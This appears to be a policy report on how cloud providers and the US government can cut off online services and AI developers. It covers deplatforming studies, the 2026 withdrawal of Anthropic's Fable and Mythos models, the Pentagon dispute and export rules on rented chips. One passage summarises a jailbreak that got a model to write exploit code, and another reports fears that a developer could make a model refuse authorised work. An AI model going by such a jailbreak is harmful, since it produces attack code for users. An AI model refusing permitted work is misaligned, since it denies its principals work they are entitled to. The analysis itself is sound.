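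Amnesty had also found signs of NSO's activity at DigitalOcean, Linode, OVHcloud and others, according to Data Center Dynamics. Linode replied that it couldn't confirm this because the addresses in the report no longer worked. NSO was probably changing them regularly to avoid discovery. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) later found that Pegasus had infected phones in 2022, including those of Mexican human rights defenders, through three new attacks that didn't require the victim to click on anything. NSO still had its engineers, software and government customers after AWS removed some of its servers.

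### Measured effects on audiences

Vu and colleagues had collected Kiwi Farms' public posts since 2013, about 10.1 million from 59,200 active users, and compared activity before and after the disruption. Posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Some discussion moved to the messaging service Telegram during the outages, and many users returned as soon as the forum came back online.

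About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members, who were the most likely to organise harassment, stayed. The publicity also brought in newcomers whose posts became more toxic during their first few weeks. The researchers called the campaign a failure because the forum and its content survived, but it halved the forum's audience, a larger effect than any earlier intervention had achieved. Their forum data end in December 2022, two months after the last long outage, which is too soon to tell whether the drop in audience was permanent.

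In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used records of 112,705 people's activity across websites, weighted to represent American users of computers and phones. While Parler was offline, from 11 January to 25 February 2021 by their dating, similar networks such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media rose.

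This result doesn't conflict with the one for Kiwi Farms. A site can lose half its visitors while those people spend just as much time on similar sites, and a study mainly of one forum would show only the loss. A provider that simply doesn't want to host violent posts succeeds as soon as it closes the account, but the Parler study is discouraging if the provider wants fewer people to read them.

Parler returned with new moderation guidelines, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users posted less toxic material than before, although they shared more links to questionable sources. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a provider changing what a customer does, rather than where it does it. The change can't be attributed to AWS alone, because Apple and Google had also removed Parler from their app stores. The study also didn't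 track what former users wrote after moving to other networks.

### What carries over to AI

A forum is easy to move because it holds little data. If each of Kiwi Farms' ten million posts took up 1,000 bytes, the text would fill 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A modest set of servers could deliver it, so a company like VanwaTech could host the forum at short notice.

A frontier developer could move its data too. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, a tiny fraction of what Unit 8200 reportedly moved within days. But the developer would have trouble finding somewhere to run the model. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and no obscure hosting company has that many to spare. If Anthropic had lost a third of the computing power it was using in December 2025, it would have had to replace the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, nearly two-thirds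 of what SpaceXAI was using at the time.

This scarcity makes a cut-off a far more serious threat to a developer than it was to WikiLeaks. But a developer that keeps copies of its model elsewhere would mostly lose time. Suppose it splits training evenly between two clouds and one cuts it off on day 30 of a 60-day run. With half the chips, the remaining 30 days of work would take 60, so the model would be a month late. This assumes the software can continue the run on fewer chips, which it may not. Losing the machines that serve paying users would harm the developer sooner, because those users could switch to a rival's model within minutes, much as Parler's users turned to Gab.

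Someone deploying an open-weight model can switch providers nearly as easily as a forum can. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the 160 gigabytes of memory on two H100s. Dozens of companies rent out H100s, and a deployer who needs only two can also buy them. Someone cut off for producing abusive images with a model running on two chips would probably be back online as quickly as the Daily Stormer was.

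The deployer loses this freedom as it grows. If two chips could serve 100 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 20,000 chips and would have to negotiate for them as a developer does. A public AI service also needs a web address and protection against attacks, as Kiwi Farms did, so companies that own no AI chips could take it offline for a time.

The forum's experience also suggests that the number of companies that refuse a customer matters more than the size of any one of them. Private companies rarely all refuse the same customer unless public anger is intense. A government can make them all refuse by issuing an order, as the United States did in 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's models.

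Companies that supply AI models can also cut off deployers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had recently bought. According to *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026), OpenAI relied on a clause that applied if Cursor changed owners, and said it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to the terms because other Musk companies had broken contracts before. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also been fighting in public and in court for years, so the stated reason may not have been the only one. OpenAI set 12 November as the final date, which gave Cursor more than ten weeks to prepare, compared with less than two days for Parler. One of Cursor's founders said talks were under way to resolve the dispute. Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX, promised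 more capacity for Claude in Cursor. A deployer that already offers several companies' models can direct its users to another one, although some may prefer the model they have lost.

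## Can a government cut off an AI developer through its cloud providers?

The US government restricted Anthropic's business in two ways in 2026. In June the Commerce Department sent an order to Anthropic itself, and within hours Anthropic withdrew two of its models everywhere, including from the clouds that resold them. Earlier in the year the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had threatened companies that did business with Anthropic, including its cloud providers, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google continued to sell Anthropic's models.

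### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer, and only selected partners could use it to look for weaknesses in software. Officials were uneasy about the model's ability to find these weaknesses before the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

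Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The table shows what followed and how good the evidence is for each step. Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources |
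| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order | Anthropic; a US official confirmed that Commerce sent it |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic took both models offline for everyone | Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal; the hour comes from press reports |
| 26 June | Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Anthropic; a letter seen by reporters |
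| 30 June | Commerce lifted the remaining controls | Anthropic; a letter seen by reporters |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services | Anthropic |

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The source at Anthropic said the company was told of a national security threat on the 1 p.m. call but was given no details.

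The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that its other models remained available.

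Cloud providers would have had the same difficulty. If the online shop had used Fable through Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have known the shop's name and billing address but not the citizenship of the shoppers who typed questions into the shop's help window. An order that applied only to foreigners therefore became a worldwide ban.

### Why the two sides disagreed about the danger

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order partly on the risk that the models would end up helping foreign military intelligence services. An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

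Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As it understood the technique, a user asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

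Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to Amazon's findings. She had read the report, which Anthropic shared with her, and said the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask.

This is fairly good evidence that Amazon's jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, but it doesn't settle whether Fable was safe to release. Fable had the same abilities as Mythos, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of them. An official who worried about this might reasonably take a narrow jailbreak as a warning. But the same reasoning would apply to any very capable model, and Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt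 nearly all new releases across the industry.

### What Amazon did

Amazon has said very little on the record. A spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company keeps such discussions private. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* notes that Amazon didn't confirm speaking to officials about Anthropic. Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon wrote the report on the jailbreak, but the accounts of Jassy's calls still come from unnamed people.

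Sources disagree about whether Amazon or the government started the conversation. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call scheduled for another purpose, and that officials then encouraged him to speak to Bessent. By this account, Amazon had already told Anthropic, and Jassy stressed that he was worried about every leading developer's models. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' sources said that at least five other companies called senior officials.

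Amazon's motives are equally unclear. It is Anthropic's rival but also its investor and reseller, so a ban on Fable would hurt Amazon too. Jassy may not have expected a ban, but he probably knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad and that a warning from him could make them worse.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by putting questions to the finished model, as independent researchers do, and didn't need to look inside Anthropic's rented servers. Amazon's advantage was that its chief executive could reach the treasury secretary the same day, and that officials had reason to take a large cloud provider's security team seriously. None of these accounts describes Amazon threatening to withhold computing power.

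### What Anthropic promised and who got access first

Access was first partly restored on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The restrictions on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

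Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in the letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

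Anthropic published more detailed commitments to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during routine programming.

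Fable returned on 1 July to Anthropic's own website, programming tools and developer platform. Anthropic promised only to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", and did so soon afterwards. Customers who bought Fable through AWS's Bedrock service therefore waited a little longer than those who bought it directly from Anthropic. The cloud providers had no say in the original decision either, since AWS removed the models at Anthropic's request.

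Cloud providers may have more say next time, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping Anthropic write a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. If governments adopt the scale, the three companies will have helped decide what counts as a good reason to withdraw models, including those that compete with their own.

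### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about contract terms. The company let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

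The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced he would label the company a "supply chain risk". Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes Hegseth's warning that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

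Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the military, and renting servers to Anthropic is a commercial activity. If Hegseth's statement had been legally binding, all three would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power without the government ordering it to shut anything down. But Trump and Hegseth made their announcements on social media, and *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither man cited any legal authority.

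The formal designation was much narrower. Hegseth signed it on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The designation barred Claude from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Microsoft could still rent servers to Anthropic and sell Claude to a bank, but it couldn't use Claude to carry out a Pentagon contract. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

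None of the three cloud providers dropped Anthropic. Amazon and Google agreed in April to invest billions more in the company, and all three were still selling Claude when the Fable order arrived in June. Technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief in a personal capacity.

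The cloud providers might have decided differently if the wider threat had been enforceable and they had faced losing all their military contracts. By April, they knew that the formal designation didn't affect most of their business with Anthropic, and a judge had already blocked part of the government's action.

### Two courts, two answers

The government relied on two laws, each with its own route for appeals (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

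In California, Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk under a law on defence purchasing. A judge blocked the designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and the government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to Anthropic's brief (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in late August the judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

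Anthropic challenged a separate designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military buys AI during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or billions.

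The same court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because any developer that keeps control of its model could change what the model refuses to do.

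Critics think the judges read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that they relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, and that the statute's wording points to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

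For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law, even though a judge has found its parallel designation illegal. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, three weeks before the Washington ruling.

### What the law allows

The US government has three main legal tools for acting against a named developer.

| Tool | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
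| Export-control letter | Tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports | Using a model over the internet may not count as an export |
| Procurement exclusion | Refuse to buy a product and keep it out of contractors' government work | Doesn't cover the contractors' other business |
| Emergency economic powers | Forbid dealings with foreign people, companies or property | Needs a foreign connection and exempts "informational materials" |

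The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a rule for everyone. Commerce has used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. BIS can issue them quickly because they need little outside agreement. The head of BIS told Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

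Export law can also apply inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own employees.

The weak point is whether someone who uses a model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues this is doubtful, because a user gets answers but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The article responds that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

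Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The law firm found some public evidence for the government's fear of foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The court had little time to consider these arguments before Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

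Procurement exclusion has a firmer legal basis, because a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. It hurts a developer that depends on government work, but it doesn't stop a cloud provider from renting machines to that developer for other purposes.

Emergency economic powers apply most directly to cloud providers. The United States used them to impose the sanctions that led to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor losing his Microsoft account, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. These powers are harder to use against an American developer, because the main law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, targets foreign threats and foreign property. The law also protects the exchange of informational materials, which might include a model's answers.

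None of these tools clearly lets the government order AWS to stop renting servers in Virginia to an American company for its American customers. Renting those servers isn't an export, the Pentagon isn't buying them, and neither party is foreign. To get that result, officials would need a new law, a more aggressive reading of an existing one, or informal pressure.

### Who had the leverage

In June, the government had far more power over Fable than any cloud provider did. If AWS alone had dropped the model, customers could still have used it through Google Cloud, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. The Commerce Department removed it from all of them in less than five hours with one letter. Anthropic disagreed with the reasons but complied because it would otherwise have faced criminal and civil penalties.

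Amazon's influence depended on officials who were willing to act. It may have determined when the order came, and perhaps whether it came at all, but the security agencies already wanted controls and other companies had also complained. A cloud provider that officials listen to can prompt government action it doesn't control. Amazon found the flaw but couldn't limit the government's response to it, and its own customers lost access to the model along with everyone else.

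The Pentagon dispute shows that cloud providers can also protect a developer. Anthropic kept its chips and most of its market because cloud providers kept serving it, which was lawful and profitable. To do more damage, the government would have needed their cooperation or a valid order to them. The June order didn't affect Anthropic's computing power either, so it could still train new models and run its older ones.

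If Anthropic had refused to obey, Commerce might have been able to act through its cloud providers. When a foreign customer uses Claude on Bedrock, AWS runs the machines that produce the answer, so under the government's theory AWS could be an exporter too. Letters to AWS, Microsoft and Google would have blocked most of the ways Anthropic reaches its customers, but they would have raised the same legal doubts as the original letter.

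Officials may not need to send such letters often. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive complained about the process. One person familiar with the Fable order told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would avoid a fight with the White House. Anthropic had an extra reason to avoid one, because it was preparing to go public and investors would worry that the government could switch off its best models.

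A foreign developer that rents from American clouds is in a weaker position than Anthropic. The United States can sanction it under emergency powers, and every American provider would then have to stop serving it, regardless of their contracts.

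## How do export controls apply to rented computing power?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For four years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy such a chip could usually rent one, because American law treated the rental as a service, not an export. In November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, closed part of this gap. Cloud providers outside the United States must now know who is using their chips, and large rentals to Chinese companies need a licence.

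### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export controls apply mainly to things that leave a country, such as chips or software. A rented chip stays in the data center. The customer sends it work over a network and gets results back, but never receives the chip or the technology inside it.

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of foreigners who used a program on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. These opinions came well before the controls on AI chips, and they spared cloud providers from checking export law every time a foreign customer logged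 in.

The gap became more important as BIS tightened the rules on sales. In October 2023 it began to require a licence for selling controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). The embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

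Suppose a company in Shanghai wanted 1,000 H100s. After October 2023 it could no longer have them shipped to a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the same chips and rent all of them to the Shanghai company. A hyperscaler could also rent it chips located in Virginia. Separate restrictions on helping foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence might have made a particular rental illegal, but they were unlikely to affect an ordinary commercial customer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the chip controls.

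### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to deal with the problem by limiting how many chips most countries could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also introduced an export control on the trained parameters of some advanced closed models.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 would be exempt from the licence requirements, while BIS would normally refuse licences for Tier 3, made up of Macau and the embargoed countries. Every other country was in Tier 2, where BIS would usually approve licences up to a national quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American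 export-control measure of chip power. A country could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

A separate exemption for small orders let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explains that one aim of the chip quotas was to limit China's use of data centres in other countries. If a quota limits Malaysia to 50,000 chips, Chinese companies can't rent more than that there, even if nobody checks who is renting them. But the quota is crude because it also limits Malaysian hospitals and universities that have nothing to do with China.

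Chip companies and several allied governments objected to the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS took eighteen months to issue the replacement.

In the meantime, exporters weren't sure which requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had also restated some older ones. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the rule created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for these sales. It didn't order data centres to stop using chips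 they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips. It's unclear how many chips Chinese companies obtained through these sales.

### Chip sales to China with conditions on remote use

In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier for some buyers in China to get a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832, about the same as an H100, though it has more memory. The chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks are over the limit, at about 40,000 TPP each.

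The law firm Pillsbury lists several conditions for exporting chips such as the H200 to China and Macau. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of each batch. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a company that had sold 400,000 H200s to American users could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The buyer also needs physical security and customer checks that prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

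This last condition is important for cloud providers because BIS attached a rule about rental to the sale of the chip. BIS could refuse to let an H200 leave the United States unless the buyer promised to screen its users, so it didn't have to claim that renting out the chip in Shanghai was an export.

Such a promise is hard to check because the buyer does the screening itself, in a country where American inspectors have little access. Chinese authorities could also order the buyer to admit a user whom the licence excludes. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the policy of selling H200s to China creates ambiguity and enforcement problems.

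Oddly, the policy also meant that BIS would now consider on its merits a Shanghai company's request for H200s at home, but would normally refuse the same chips for the company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for BIS's chip controls, to cover remote access as well as exports. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service.

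The bill is therefore broader than a ban on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. It could apply to any item under the export regulations, including software, wherever the machine is located. It would let BIS require licences, but BIS would still have to decide which uses need one.

Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It was still pending in late June 2026, when supporters such as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) were collecting endorsements.

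### The November 2026 rule

BIS went ahead without the bill and filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. An interim final rule applies while the agency collects public comments and decides whether to change it. Comments on this one are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual advance notice.

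The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because an executive order directed agencies to use the new term.

The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. The main clauses work as follows.

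A company needs a licence to send a covered chip to a data centre outside the United States that rents a large amount of computing power to certain customers. This applies whether the company exports the chip from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The data centre can be in any foreign country, although some early news reports suggested that the rule applied only to embargoed countries. The requirement covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that building a covered chip into a foreign-made product doesn't remove the requirement, even if the American parts are a tiny share of the product's value.

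**Knowledge.** The requirement applies if the company has "knowledge" of the intended use when it makes the shipment or transfer. In export law, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A server maker that sells 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian company whose only customer is a Chinese AI laboratory couldn't protect itself by never asking who that customer was.

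The clause applies to customers that are headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The customer's billing address and the place its engineers log in from don't matter. A Chinese company's Singapore office is therefore covered, but a German company's Beijing office is not. The clause covers computing power provided "to or for" such a customer, directly or indirectly, so buying through a reseller doesn't avoid it.

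**Threshold.** The licence requirement begins when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to these customers.

BIS counts data centres as one if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by dividing its chips among them. For example, 300 H100s in each of three linked sites come to 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the sites weren't linked, each would be counted separately, at only 4.7 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

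A data centre might buy chips for local customers and take on a large Chinese customer a year later. Its owner or operator, or another company making the transfer, then needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

**Existing services.** Data centres that provided this much computing power to covered companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so a provider could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. Under the rule, those without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

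The requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products or a social network uses to choose posts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this is because these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban large rentals to Chinese companies outright. Its effect will depend on how many licences officials grant and on what conditions.

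The table compares ways in which a company based in Shanghai could get 1,000 H200s.

| Arrangement | Just before the rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the chips for use in China | Licence, decided case by case | No change |
| Buy them for a subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence, normally refused | No change |
| Rent them from one Malaysian data centre | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
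| Rent 500 from each of two separate Malaysian data centres | No licence | No licence under the rental clause |
| Rent them from a data centre in Virginia | No licence | Apparently no change |

The last row follows from the way BIS wrote the rule, which applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. AWS does none of these things when it buys a chip and uses it in Virginia.

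### Five more countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other senior officials. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip purchases.

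This requirement doesn't apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files certain reports. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each ordered 10,000 chips for neighbouring data centres, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence. The delay and uncertainty of licensing could make it harder for local cloud providers to compete, and local AI developers might rent from American hyperscalers instead.

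The exemption covers only the country requirement, so Microsoft's Malaysian data centre would still need a licence if it rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters, and made it harder for some foreign chip designers to show that factories may make their chips without a licence.

### How many chips the threshold allows

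To calculate a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The hardware performs half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8 bits, but each counts for twice as much, so the total is the same. A customer therefore can't get below the limit by promising to use a different precision.

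| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Chip in a GB200 rack | About 40,000 | About 300 |

A customer with 757 H100s would be just under the limit, at 11.98 million TPP. Four GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, come to about 11.5 million TPP, and a fifth would exceed the limit. The machines OpenAI was using in December 2025 came to roughly 2,300 times the limit.

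The method for estimating training from a cloud bill also shows what a customer could do with this many chips. If 758 H100s run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of their 16-bit peak:

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. At that rate, 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or one with 26 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token could be several times larger in total for the same amount of computing.

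These models would be useful but far from the largest. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take the same 758 chips more than ten years, though using 8-bit numbers might cut that to a little over five. The 758-chip threshold therefore leaves room for a university, a start-up or a company adapting an existing open-weight model. A developer trying to match the leading American models would exceed it almost immediately.

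But the limit restricts only the size of a rental, so a customer could keep 757 H100s for a year and do about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training without the provider needing a licence. The customer could also rent 757 from each of several unrelated providers. Combining those machines for one training run would be difficult, but the customer could easily use them for separate experiments or to answer users' questions.

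The rule treats running a model the same way as training one. If two H100s can serve 100 people at once, the threshold of 758 H100s is enough to serve about 38,000. A moderately popular Chinese chatbot could therefore need more than the threshold, even if its developer trained the model in China.

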